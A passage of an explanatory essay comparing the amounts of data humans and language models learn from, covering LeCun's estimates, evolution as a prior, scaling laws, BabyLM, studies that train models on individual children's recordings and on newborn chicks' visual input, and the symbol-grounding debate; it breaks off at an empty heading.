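The best-known comparison of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, which gives a total of about 10¹⁵ bytes. He assumed a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish. By these estimates, the child has received about 50 times more data. LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it.

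LeCun's arithmetic is right, but 20 megabytes a second is 160 million bits a second, about 13 times the rate in the table for what leaves the eyes. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his 2026 version puts all the text on the internet and the child's visual input at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes each. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying that the child has seen "as much data as the biggest LLM". Since 2024, his figure for text has risen fivefold and his figure for the child has fallen tenfold. The child's new figure works out to about 14 million bits a second, which is close to the estimate based on guinea pigs.

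An equal total is less striking than a 50-fold lead, but it still supports part of LeCun's case because a child reaches it in four years. In a 2024 interview with LeCun, Lex Fridman raised a different objection, suggesting that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more useful information than a byte of video. LeCun replied that language is only an approximate record of what people perceive and think, and that people rely on mental models that have little to do with words when they build or grasp something.

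### Why no unit is neutral

A count of words leaves out nearly everything a child learns from, including years of looking at the world. The LessWrong post suggests that a child who is shown a zebra and told its name needs only that one example, because those years have already taught the child to divide the world into objects and animals.

Counting raw sensory bits, by contrast, overstates how much humans learn from. Multiplying a fixed rate by waking time counts an hour in front of a blank wall the same as an hour at a market. If intelligence came from these bits, people born blind would be far behind, yet they are about as intelligent as anyone else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, recalls that vision accounts for more than 99% of sensory data. On that figure, a blind 18-year-old has received at most a hundredth of what a sighted one has, and the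 740-fold lead over the model shrinks to about 7-fold. Patel also raises the objection about blind people. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count of signs, which are also language.

Byrnes points out that a comparison that includes what humans see should also include the pictures and video a multimodal model is trained on. The table leaves these out, and they could add a lot to the model's total.

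The figure of 10 bits a second excludes what people take in without acting on it. Zheng and Meister anticipated the objection that the brain learns a great deal unconsciously from the images that pass over the retina. They discussed kittens whose brains partly rewired because they grew up seeing only vertical stripes. The kittens saw a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, and learning that restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who absorbed 10 bits a second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

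Those estimates measure what the learner ends up knowing, not how much data the learner needed. It might take thousands of noisy images to establish two bits about the angles of edges, just as it takes many tosses to find out whether a coin is slightly biased. Premise 3 is about the data a learner received, and the model's 32 trillion tokens are also a count of data received. The last row of the table therefore compares what a human ends up knowing with the data a model received, which exaggerates the model's advantage.

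The amount of text in a token depends on the method used to split the text. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another model, counts 12.5 trillion tokens of pretraining data using the model's own method, and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other methods it compares.

The deeper difficulty is that the same data teaches different learners different amounts. A page of Hungarian teaches a good deal to someone who reads Hungarian and almost nothing to someone who doesn't. How much a learner gets from a bit depends on its prior, so there is no common unit for comparing the data of two learners with different priors.

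### Frank's explanations of the gap

Measured in words, language models learn from far more data than humans do. In 2023, Frank estimated the gap at three to five orders of magnitude. Using DeepSeek-V4's corpus instead of those of the models he considered, the gap is nearly five to more than six orders of magnitude. He offers four explanations, which could all be partly true.

Infants may be born with "core knowledge" of objects, agents and events, or with brains structured to learn it quickly. Some deaf children have invented their own gesture systems, which fits this explanation.

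*Richer input.* Children see, hear and touch the things people talk about, which helps them connect words to the world, while a text-only model receives only language. This probably explains how a child can learn "zebra" from a single example. It is a less convincing explanation of general intelligence, because people do so well without sight or hearing, although none of them lacked every sense.

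*Active and social learning.* Adults speak to children in simpler sentences and a smaller vocabulary, often in exchanges the child takes part in. Frank notes that developers now train models on human feedback, and suggests that this is probably why products like ChatGPT respond so appropriately. But that training comes after pretraining on trillions of tokens. It is evidence that interaction helps a model use what it has learned, but it doesn't show whether a model that interacted from the start would need less text.

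Researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with a lot of help. Frank calls for giving both the same tests, but expects a gap to remain because adults pass most of the tests that models pass, despite having been exposed to far less language.

The tests could also be misleading because learning efficiency, which AI researchers call sample efficiency, depends on the level of skill reached. A model that can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on tax law has reached levels that no child has, and some of the 24 trillion words went into that breadth. According to the LessWrong post, models can learn almost as much from reading the same text four times as from reading four times as much text, but companies usually find new text cheaper than repetition. The size of the corpus is therefore an upper limit on what the model needed. The number of words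 a child hears is also an upper limit, since children at the bottom of Frank's range hear a tenth as much as those at the top and still learn to talk and follow the rules of a new game.

Frank recommends holding the data constant to see what difference the learner's design makes. The BabyLM challenge does this by having entrants train models on 10 or 100 million words.

### Evolution as pretraining

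Frank's innate knowledge has to come from evolution, which suggests that the child's training started hundreds of millions of years before birth. In *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how much evolution could have passed on:

- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ DNA letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, which makes 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
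- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out the neuron at the end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A full list of the human brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if DNA did nothing except describe the brain. Humans therefore cannot inherit their exact wiring, as a worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections can.

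Zador concludes that the genome contains rules for wiring a brain, and a short rule can specify a very large network. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would produce a grid of any size. Another of his examples is to take the rules of Go and find the network that plays it best. Wiring rules in the genome can also produce complicated behaviour without teaching. Young deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, have since used artificial networks to model how a complex circuit could arise from a comparatively simple genome.

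Zador argues that a network's training should not be compared with a child's learning alone, because training has to accomplish what two processes do together: an outer loop of evolution over generations and an inner loop of learning within one life. He suggests that some of what is usually called "supervised learning", meaning training on labelled examples, could just as well be called "supervised evolution".

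Patel uses the same limit for the opposite purpose, arguing that the genome cannot be a pretrained model because it has room for only 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. (His figure counts a whole byte for each DNA letter. The correct figure is about a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument.) He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for learning, and that each brain still has to learn its connections during its lifetime.

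The two agree that nobody inherits a trained network. They disagree about how much learning a small inheritance can save, which its size does not determine. For example, engineers often design image networks to assume that a feature such as an edge looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. This assumption can be stated in one sentence, yet it saves the network from learning to detect edges separately in each part of the picture. The whole genome contains as many bits as about 1.5 billion tokens of text, or 0.005% of DeepSeek-V4's corpus, but a bit of prior knowledge is not equivalent to a bit of data.

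Engineers have tried giving language models a better start of this kind. The LessWrong post describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a network on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns, each generated by a hidden rule, before it saw any ordinary text. The network then learned from text, mathematics or code about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this training, and did better than one first trained on ten times as much ordinary web text. A useful prior therefore doesn't need to contain facts about the world. But even a 1.6-fold improvement is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold gap between the amounts of data humans and language models learn from.

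Evolution also prepared humans better for some skills than others. Ng notes that mammals have existed for about 200 million years, speech for perhaps 100,000 and writing for about 5,500. Natural selection has therefore had plenty of time to adapt brains to seeing and moving, very little to adapt them to reading, and none to adapt them to programming.

### What an adult should be compared with

Patel's second reply to the argument from evolution is that if the trillions of tokens in pretraining made up for what evolution gave humans, a pretrained model should learn new skills with as little training as an educated adult needs. Patel says it doesn't. To teach a model a skill such as polishing a Word document, companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. In one common training method, the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a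 student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

The LessWrong post instead compares the adult with a trained model that learns from its prompt. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, or pick up a new notation from one example. According to the post, a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons similarly build on nearly two decades of pretraining, and the most extreme data ratios come from comparing educated humans with networks that start untrained.

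An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much prior knowledge adults bring to a new task. People finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise a ladder or a monster, the same game took more than 20 minutes, and many players fell back on memorising moves. A learning program tested on a smaller version barely slowed down without most of these cues, because it had never used them. The experiment doesn't show whether the players' expectations came from evolution or from childhood, but that doesn't matter for this comparison.

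In-context learning resembles an adult reading a manual and starting work more than one learning a trade, because the model's weights stay the same and the new skill is lost when the prompt is removed. Prompts are also limited in length. One of a million tokens, the size DeepSeek-V4 is designed for, holds about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If a skill takes longer to acquire than that, or has to last, developers generally have to change the weights, and Patel's complaint applies in those cases. His evidence is indirect, because job advertisements and the size of the industry show how much data companies buy, and a company that wants expert, reliable work for millions of customers may buy far more than a model needs to become competent.

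The two sides also disagree about size. The LessWrong post argues that brains learn from less because they are bigger, with about 150 trillion connections against a rumoured 10 trillion weights in one of the largest models. Patel answers with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 to the results of training many language models:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the average penalty for wrong predictions, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the penalty that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. The second term, *A*/*N*^α, is the penalty due to the network's limited size, and the third, *B*/*D*^β, is the penalty due to limited data. The computation needed for training grows with *N* × *D*. When a network reaches a given *L* with the least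 computation, its size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times its data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large without making predictions worse. It would therefore need 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. Patel rounds this to ten.

If the formula holds, size explains one order of magnitude out of about five. But the formula describes networks of a certain design and range of sizes, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a brain, which is larger and learns differently. The post also offers another explanation, that brains probably learn from imagined experience, which language models hardly do. EfficientZero V2, a program that plans inside its own model of a game, scored higher on average than human players across 26 Atari games after only two hours of play, although it scored lower on 11 of them.

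Byrnes doubts that this sort of efficiency is relevant when comparing AI with humans. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, played 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games and simulated the rest, he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about it. People pay little attention to their senses while replaying a memory, so for humans imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it.

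The disagreement is easiest to test with driving. Patel says that self-driving cars are trained on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager's total experience, including 16 years of ordinary life. According to the LessWrong post, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 3,600 times a 16-year-old's waking hours, which is within Patel's range. Waymo's 200 million miles are only about 70 times as much, not counting billions of simulated miles. The post attributes much of the remaining gap to the small computers in cars, which can only run small networks.

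Byrnes accepts that 30 hours of lessons should not be compared with all the data a company has collected, but he thinks a fair comparison still shows a gap. He says no known method could learn for the equivalent of 18 years from virtual worlds, videos and books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. The post's author replies that an enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and puts the chance of that at perhaps 60%. Nobody has tried this yet, but researchers have run smaller experiments of this kind, using about as many words or as much video as a child is exposed to.

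## Giving machines a child's or a newborn animal's input

Of the two fair comparisons in step 4, only giving a machine human conditions is ethical. Some researchers have given machines about as many words as a child hears, and others have used recordings of what particular children heard and saw. The closest match in input so far is between machines and newborn chicks, because an experimenter can control everything a chick sees from the day it hatches.

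### A child's number of words

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, roughly what a person has encountered by age 13, or on at most 10 million. Entrants can use their own text or the organisers' corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the corpus's main parts as 28 million words of transcribed talk with children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Since 2025, a model may train on its text no more than about ten times, because the organisers consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child.

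Many of the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, as Hu and Frank's low-demand method did. BLiMP, a test of grammar, uses pairs such as "The girls hurt themselves" and "The girls hurt herself", so guessing scores 50%. EWoK tests everyday knowledge in the same way, such as knowing that if Ali faces a piano and turns left, the piano is on his right. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the official tests also measure how well a model predicts people's reading times and the ages at which children learn words.

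Small models come closest to large ones in grammar. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries beat some of the leading large models of the time on grammar tests. The 2026 round added a track in which the 100 million words are split between English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in the main 100-million-word track was 80.75% as of 6 May 2026, and that a model trained only on French scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) finds that models trained on child-scale text generally still do worse than people on grammar tests.

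The gap is much wider for in-context learning. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, wanted to replace the tests that require extra training with questions in the prompt, but models trained on 100 million words could not learn reliably from a prompt. They cite earlier work on induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. These heads develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and even ten passes through 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens.

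A 13-year-old who has encountered the same number of words as a BabyLM model can learn a card game from a short explanation. BabyLM matches the number of words but not the teenager's 13 years of seeing and doing things, so it cannot show whether the teenager's advantage comes from that experience or from the brain's prior.

The organisers tried to add some of the missing experience by supplying 2.9 million captioned pictures in one track, but none of that track's entries beat the organisers' own models. However, captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child sees while growing up, and Choshen and colleagues add that few teams entered.

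Changing the network or its training objective helped most. One 2025 winner learned by restoring hidden words in stages instead of always predicting the next one. Many teams instead tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text before hard text. According to Bazin and colleagues, orders that people devised in advance have not consistently helped, but orders that adapt to the model's predictions have made a substantial difference.

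The text doesn't have to resemble what children hear, either. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on speech to children with models trained on Wikipedia in English, French and German, and found that speech to children gave no consistent advantage in learning grammar. It made up only about a tenth of the 2024 winner's training text. A third came from textbooks and stories that another language model had written. That model was trained on vastly more than 100 million words, so some of what it learned may have reached the winner in concentrated form. Parents, too, pass on what they learned from decades of listening and reading.

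### Transcripts from individual families

BabyLM's corpus mixes speech from many homes with books and subtitles, in proportions that no single child encountered. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, instead trained a separate model on transcripts from each of 20 English-speaking families, and other models on mixtures. The transcripts come from videos filmed from the viewpoint of children between 6 and 36 months old. One family provided about 1,000 tokens and another about 725,000.

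The table gives results for one of their network designs, a version of GPT-2. Guessing would score 50% on the three tests reported as percentages. The test of inherited properties checks, for example, whether a model gives a higher probability to a made-up animal having feathers when it reads that the animal is a kind of bird. The last column is the correlation between the model's and people's judgments of how similar pairs of words are in meaning.

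| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Inherited properties | World knowledge | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,000 | 55.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% | 0.05 |
| The largest single family | 726,000 | 58.1% | 50.2% | 50.1% | 0.04 |
| All 20 families | 2.8 million | 67.1% | 50.5% | 50.1% | 0.15 |

Grammar improved clearly with more data and the sense of which words are similar improved a little, but world knowledge stayed at chance. One explanation is that people seldom explain the world to toddlers in full sentences, because toddlers can see it. For example, a parent who says "careful, it's hot" relies on the child to notice the pan.

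The amounts are too small to settle this, however. Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, so the largest family's transcripts cover between a few weeks and several months of listening. Feng and colleagues also trained models on up to 200 million words of made-up conversations between parents and children, and these models improved more on meaning and world knowledge. But GPT-4 wrote the conversations, so they may contain more general knowledge per word than real family talk.

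Model performance depended on more than the amount of text. It varied with the family the text came from, and both the mix of words and the way people took turns in conversation helped predict it. The probabilities the models gave to individual words were also related to the ages at which children learned those words.

### Words together with what the child saw

If toddlers can see what their parents leave unsaid, a model might learn more from the same words when it is also given images of the scene. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested this with 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera on one child's head. The child wore it from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months, and the recordings cover about 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, assuming 12 a day.

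The researchers paired still frames from the video with what someone was saying at the time. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training raised the similarity between the two lists when the frame and the utterance belonged together and lowered it when they did not. For frame *i* in a group of frames and utterances, the penalty was:

−log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) )

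Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model distinguishes between similarities. Language models minimise the same penalty, −log *p*, but here *p* is the probability of picking the right utterance for a frame. A similar term uses the probability of picking the right frame for an utterance.

A single pairing is weak evidence of what a word means, since a parent may say "ball" while the child looks at a dog. But over many pairings, "ball" occurs with balls more often than with anything else. The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's footage and having it choose the frame that matched. It was right 62% of the time, against 25% by chance. A much larger model, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored about 67%. When the researchers shuffled the pairings before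 training, the model did little better than chance, so it must have learned from which words occurred with which images.

A fairly general learner can begin to connect a small set of common words to things using only a small fraction of one child's experience. The connections were not very flexible, though. On clean photographs of 64 kinds of objects, the model chose correctly only about 35% of the time.

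The input was also easier than a child's in one respect, because the model received written words and never had to find where one word ends and the next begins, as Vong told PsyPost in *AI autonomously learns language through the experience of a single child*. It was poorer in that the model learned from still frames, so it could not see a ball being thrown. The model also had particular trouble with the word "hand". In an article reposted by Portside, Vong suggested that this is because babies, unlike the model, have hands of their own and a lot of experience with them.

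### Speech in the order the child heard it

Dividing speech into words is hard because speakers rarely pause between them. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, reviews models that learn from sound without built-in linguistic knowledge. The most ambitious attempt to do this with individual children comes from Uri Hasson's group at Princeton, which recorded 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of the children's first thousand days. *Science* published the group's modelling study in autumn 2026. In the preprint, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of eight children, on 6 to 27 million words of speech per child.

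Each model had two networks and a word list:

1. The first network took in speech in slices of 20 milliseconds and learned, without labels, to sort them into 512 kinds of sound.
2. The second network learned to predict the next sound from the sounds before it.
3. A word went on the list after the second network had confidently predicted at least 90% of its length on 15 occasions. The researchers tested this each week on the following week's speech, which the model had not yet heard.

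The model trained on the recordings in order, one day at a time. After each day's speech, it also processed a sample of earlier speech, mostly from recent days. The researchers call this replay and compare it to the way the brain strengthens memories during sleep.

By a simulated age of 12 to 15 months, the models had learned an average of 37.5 of the 39 phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of English. Models with enough recordings later learned thousands of words. Using a checklist of 649 common words, the researchers compared each model's vocabulary growth with its child's, which caregivers reported monthly. Model and child reached the same vocabulary size an average of 22 days apart.

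The researchers also trained the model of one child, whom they call Coral, on less data. With all the speech, the model learned nearly the whole checklist by a simulated 24 months. With 70% of it, the model learned about 90% as many words, and with 30% it learned only 80 words. With 10%, or slightly less than an hour of speech a day, it learned none. Reducing the data affected rare words most, and with half the data the model's total vocabulary was only 19% of what it reached with all of it. Removing replay, so that the model went through the speech only once, was just as damaging. The model needed about 25 to 30 passes a day.

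From 14 months, each simulated day contained eight hours of speech, so 25 passes come to 200 hours of audio. To fit that into a night, a child's brain would have to replay speech many times faster than people speak it, or else learn from far less replay. Cutting data or replay may also have reduced how many times the model adjusted its weights, unless the researchers compensated for it. If so, the drop in performance partly reflects less training, not only less experience.

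The close match between the growth curves is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used each child's curve to set up that child's model. They used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often the model updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew about half the checklist to time the second network's main learning phase. They also picked the amount of replay that gave the best match. A model tuned this way should reach the halfway point at about the right time. They did not tune the steepness of the curve directly, and it matched only partly, because the models started later and then learned faster. Caregivers also stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, so the later part of each child's curve is an extrapolation.

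"Knowing" a word also means different things for a child and a model. A caregiver ticks "ball" if the child seems to understand it, while the model only has to predict how the word sounds. It has nothing to connect the sound to, unlike Vong's model, which could pick out the ball.

The sound was also cleaner than in real homes, because the researchers removed noise by having one program transcribe the recordings and another read the transcripts aloud in eight adult female voices. Both programs had already been trained extensively on English, so their speech was probably more regular than that of real families. The finding about phonemes is still informative, because it does not depend on matching a child's timetable. The speech around a child is regular enough for a network that starts with random weights to learn the sounds of English and the forms of many words, at least when the speech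 is clean and repeated many times.

### Chicks and machines in the same chamber

No child in these studies received the same input as its model, because the children also saw, touched and tasted things that nobody recorded. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, avoids this problem by studying newborn chicks. A chick can walk and see soon after hatching, and it imprints, meaning it becomes attached to the first conspicuous moving thing it sees and stays close to it. An experimenter can therefore test whether a chick recognises an object without training it.

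In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience* (2013), Wood hatched chicks in darkness and moved them to chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw one virtual object, turning through a limited range of angles. In the second week, one screen showed this object from new angles while the other showed an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time near the first object, even when it looked quite different from anything they had seen, so a week with one object was enough for them to recognise it from many sides.

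Image-recognition networks often learn from millions of pictures, but they can also learn under these conditions. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a copy of the chambers in a video-game engine, moved a simulated chick around in it and recorded what it would have seen. They trained networks from scratch on these images alone, without labels. The networks learned by treating images close together in time as probably showing the same thing. Like the chicks, the trained networks recognised the object from new angles. An earlier study by Wood's group had found the same for a different type of network.

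This is the nearest thing to an equal-input test, although several things still differed:

| | Chick | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Real chamber with one virtual object | Simulated copy of the chamber with the same object |
| New angles in the test | Same | Same |
| Choice of what to look at | The chick's own movements | The path of a simulated chick |
| Starting point | A brain that developed for three weeks in the egg | A designed network with random weights |
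| Use of the images | Seen live | Stored and used repeatedly |
| Evidence of recognition | Time spent near each screen | A simple classifier that learned from labelled examples |

The last row matters because the researchers gave the networks help that the chicks did not get. A chick has to turn recognition into behaviour by itself, but the networks relied on a classifier, which only shows that their output contains enough information to tell the objects apart.

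Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed this help in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*. Their artificial agents moved around the simulated chambers themselves, with a built-in motivation to explore instead of a reward for recognising anything. Like the chicks, the agents came to prefer the object they grew up with. But almost all the chicks recognised it from new angles, while the agents tended to recognise it only from familiar ones. The machines therefore matched the chicks when they only had to learn to see, but not when they had to learn to see and act together. This may be because the combined task is harder or because of how these agents learned, so the result may not hold for better designs.

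The same method can show what a chick does not need to learn. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood and colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where objects that went out of sight reappeared somewhere else. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, yet they still behaved as if a hidden object stays where it was. A learner that relied only on its data would have expected the object to be somewhere else, so at least some of a chick's knowledge of objects is a strong prior.

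### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists have long argued that human language depends on a prior of this kind. The argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which goes back to Noam Chomsky, runs roughly as follows:

1. The speech a child hears is compatible with many different grammars.
2. Children nevertheless arrive at the same complex rules, including for kinds of sentences they have rarely or never heard.
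3. So something other than the speech must narrow down the possibilities.
4. That something is an innate set of constraints specific to language, which Chomsky called Universal Grammar.

English questions are the standard example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child could conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for simple sentences. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children rarely make. Yet children rarely hear sentences that would rule out the first rule.

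Step 3 is uncontroversial, because every learner needs some bias to go beyond its data. The dispute is about step 4, and child-scale models are relevant because nobody builds rules of grammar into them. If such a model learned the right rule from the speech a child hears, that rule would not require an innate constraint specific to language. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the lack of Universal Grammar, a poor general learning method, or the lack of everything a child gets besides words.

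Yedetore and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two types of network on 9.6 million words of speech to children. The networks learned the surface patterns of the text well, but the English questions they formed fitted an incorrect rule based on word order better than the correct rule. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, found a similar failure with sentences like "I know who Ann met yesterday and will visit tomorrow". Adding "you" after "visit" makes this sentence ungrammatical, but models trained on roughly a child's amount of text did not reliably prefer the correct version. One model improved considerably after extra training on examples of such sentences, so it could represent the pattern. The ordinary text probably contained too little evidence of it, as Chomsky's argument would predict.

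The high BLiMP scores point the other way, since they show how much grammar a network can learn from 100 million words without any built-in rules. Bazin and colleagues do not take a side on innateness, but they give several reasons why such scores tell us less about children than they seem to:

- *The text.* Nobody has established what mixture of speech, books and other sources a child really gets, and the proportion of transcribed speech in the training text ranges from 0% to 100% across the studies they compare.
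- *Repetition.* A model that goes through 100 million words ten times has had more practice than a child who hears each sentence once. The organisers of the early rounds answered that people can go on learning from their memories, which Bazin and colleagues consider an unsupported assumption.
- *Network design.* Some of the best models learn by filling in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it. A listener cannot hear the end of a sentence first, and such models are not designed to produce sentences.
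- *Pairs of sentences.* People can judge a single sentence without a second one to compare it with. Some researchers also argue that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mostly on its meaning.

BabyLM also has something like the outer loop of evolution that Zador describes. Each year, teams adopt the designs that did best on the previous year's tests, which mostly measure English grammar. A network with the winning design starts training with random weights, but people selected the design for learning grammar from few words. After enough rounds of this selection, it would be hard to say that the network had no prior suited to language.

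The results so far challenge the strongest claims on both sides. Hasson's and Vong's models learned some words and sounds without the innate linguistic knowledge that some people say this learning requires. However, networks get wrong some of the constructions that made linguists doubt that general learning is enough for grammar. The chick results don't directly support either side, because recognising objects is very different from learning grammar, and evolution has had far longer to prepare brains for object recognition.

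### Acting, choosing and being answered

None of these machines learned under fully childlike conditions. Like Held and Hein's carried kittens, Vong's model saw scenes change with someone else's movements. Hasson's models could not point at something to hear its name. Wood's agents could move and choose where to look, but they had no language and nobody to talk to.

Replies are the hardest of these inputs to supply. BabyLM tried to provide them with an interaction track, where a small model could learn from a larger one. In the organisers' own version, the small model continued an unfinished text, and the larger one rewrote the continuation to make it more grammatical, coherent and relevant. The small model then learned from the corrected text and learned to prefer it to its own. Some entries beat this baseline, but none beat the best models trained without interaction. This exchange is also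 very unlike a toddler saying "juice" and getting some. *Wanting to be Understood*, by Xu, Ralston and colleagues, comes closer by simulating a parent and a child who have to communicate, and it compares this with learning by prediction alone.

Some evidence suggests that choosing helps. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language*, describes a virtual robot at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan that learned language twice as fast when researchers gave it a form of curiosity. It also played around and made grammatical mistakes like a toddler's. A virtual robot's world and language are far simpler than a child's, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

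Better recordings would not solve this problem. When a baby babbles and a parent replies, the reply depends on what the baby just did. A model trained on the recording gets replies to the baby's babbling, not its own, and it cannot find out what would have happened if the baby had reached for the cup instead of the spoon. To learn from its own actions, a machine would have to be in the home, or in a simulated home with people who respond to it.

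## Whether a learner without a body can understand

A text-only model's lack of a body, senses and company excuses its failures only if a learner in its position could understand language. Some critics say that no such learner could, because text cannot teach what words mean. In their view, a model that had read ten times as much would understand no more.

### A dictionary, an octopus and a library

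Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked readers to imagine learning Chinese with nothing but a dictionary written in Chinese. Every entry explains symbols with more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them is about. Someone who already speaks another language would find this very difficult. Codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts, but Harnad thought they succeed only because they have a first language and experience of the world. He thought learning Chinese as a *first* language this way would be impossible.

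Harnad's solution is to connect some words to things the learner can recognise with its senses. A child who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) represents a dictionary as a network of words and examines how large a vocabulary a learner must already understand to learn the rest from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2016) later found that about 1% of a dictionary's words, if well chosen, are enough to define all the others. If Harnad is right, a learner needs some direct experience, but only of a few things.

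Harnad aimed his argument at the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he proposed using them to connect names to sensory input. But a text-only language model is a neural network without sensory input, so it seems to face a similar problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) names this problem after vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with.

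Bender and Koller (2020) made the best-known argument of this kind about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They call the marks on a page or the sounds of speech *form*. Meaning, for them, links form to something outside language, in particular to what a speaker intends to communicate. They treat it as a set of pairs of an expression and an intent that people can use it to convey. On this view, understanding an expression means recovering the intent. A learner that sees only form gets expressions but never intents, so they conclude that it cannot learn the pairs, whatever its design and however much text it gets. According to *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), this reasoning is convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all.

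Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages, and A takes the reply as meaningful. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words "stick" and "bear" to actual sticks or bears.

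In the lecture slides *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, Bender (2023) puts a person in the octopus's place and asks whether they could learn Thai. The person is alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food, but someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any language other than Thai. Without an illustrated encyclopedia to help, the person could look for short strings that recur everywhere and guess that they are grammatical words, or look for what is obviously a translation of a familiar book. Bender concludes that only strategies that bring in outside information work.

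### What the reader in the library keeps

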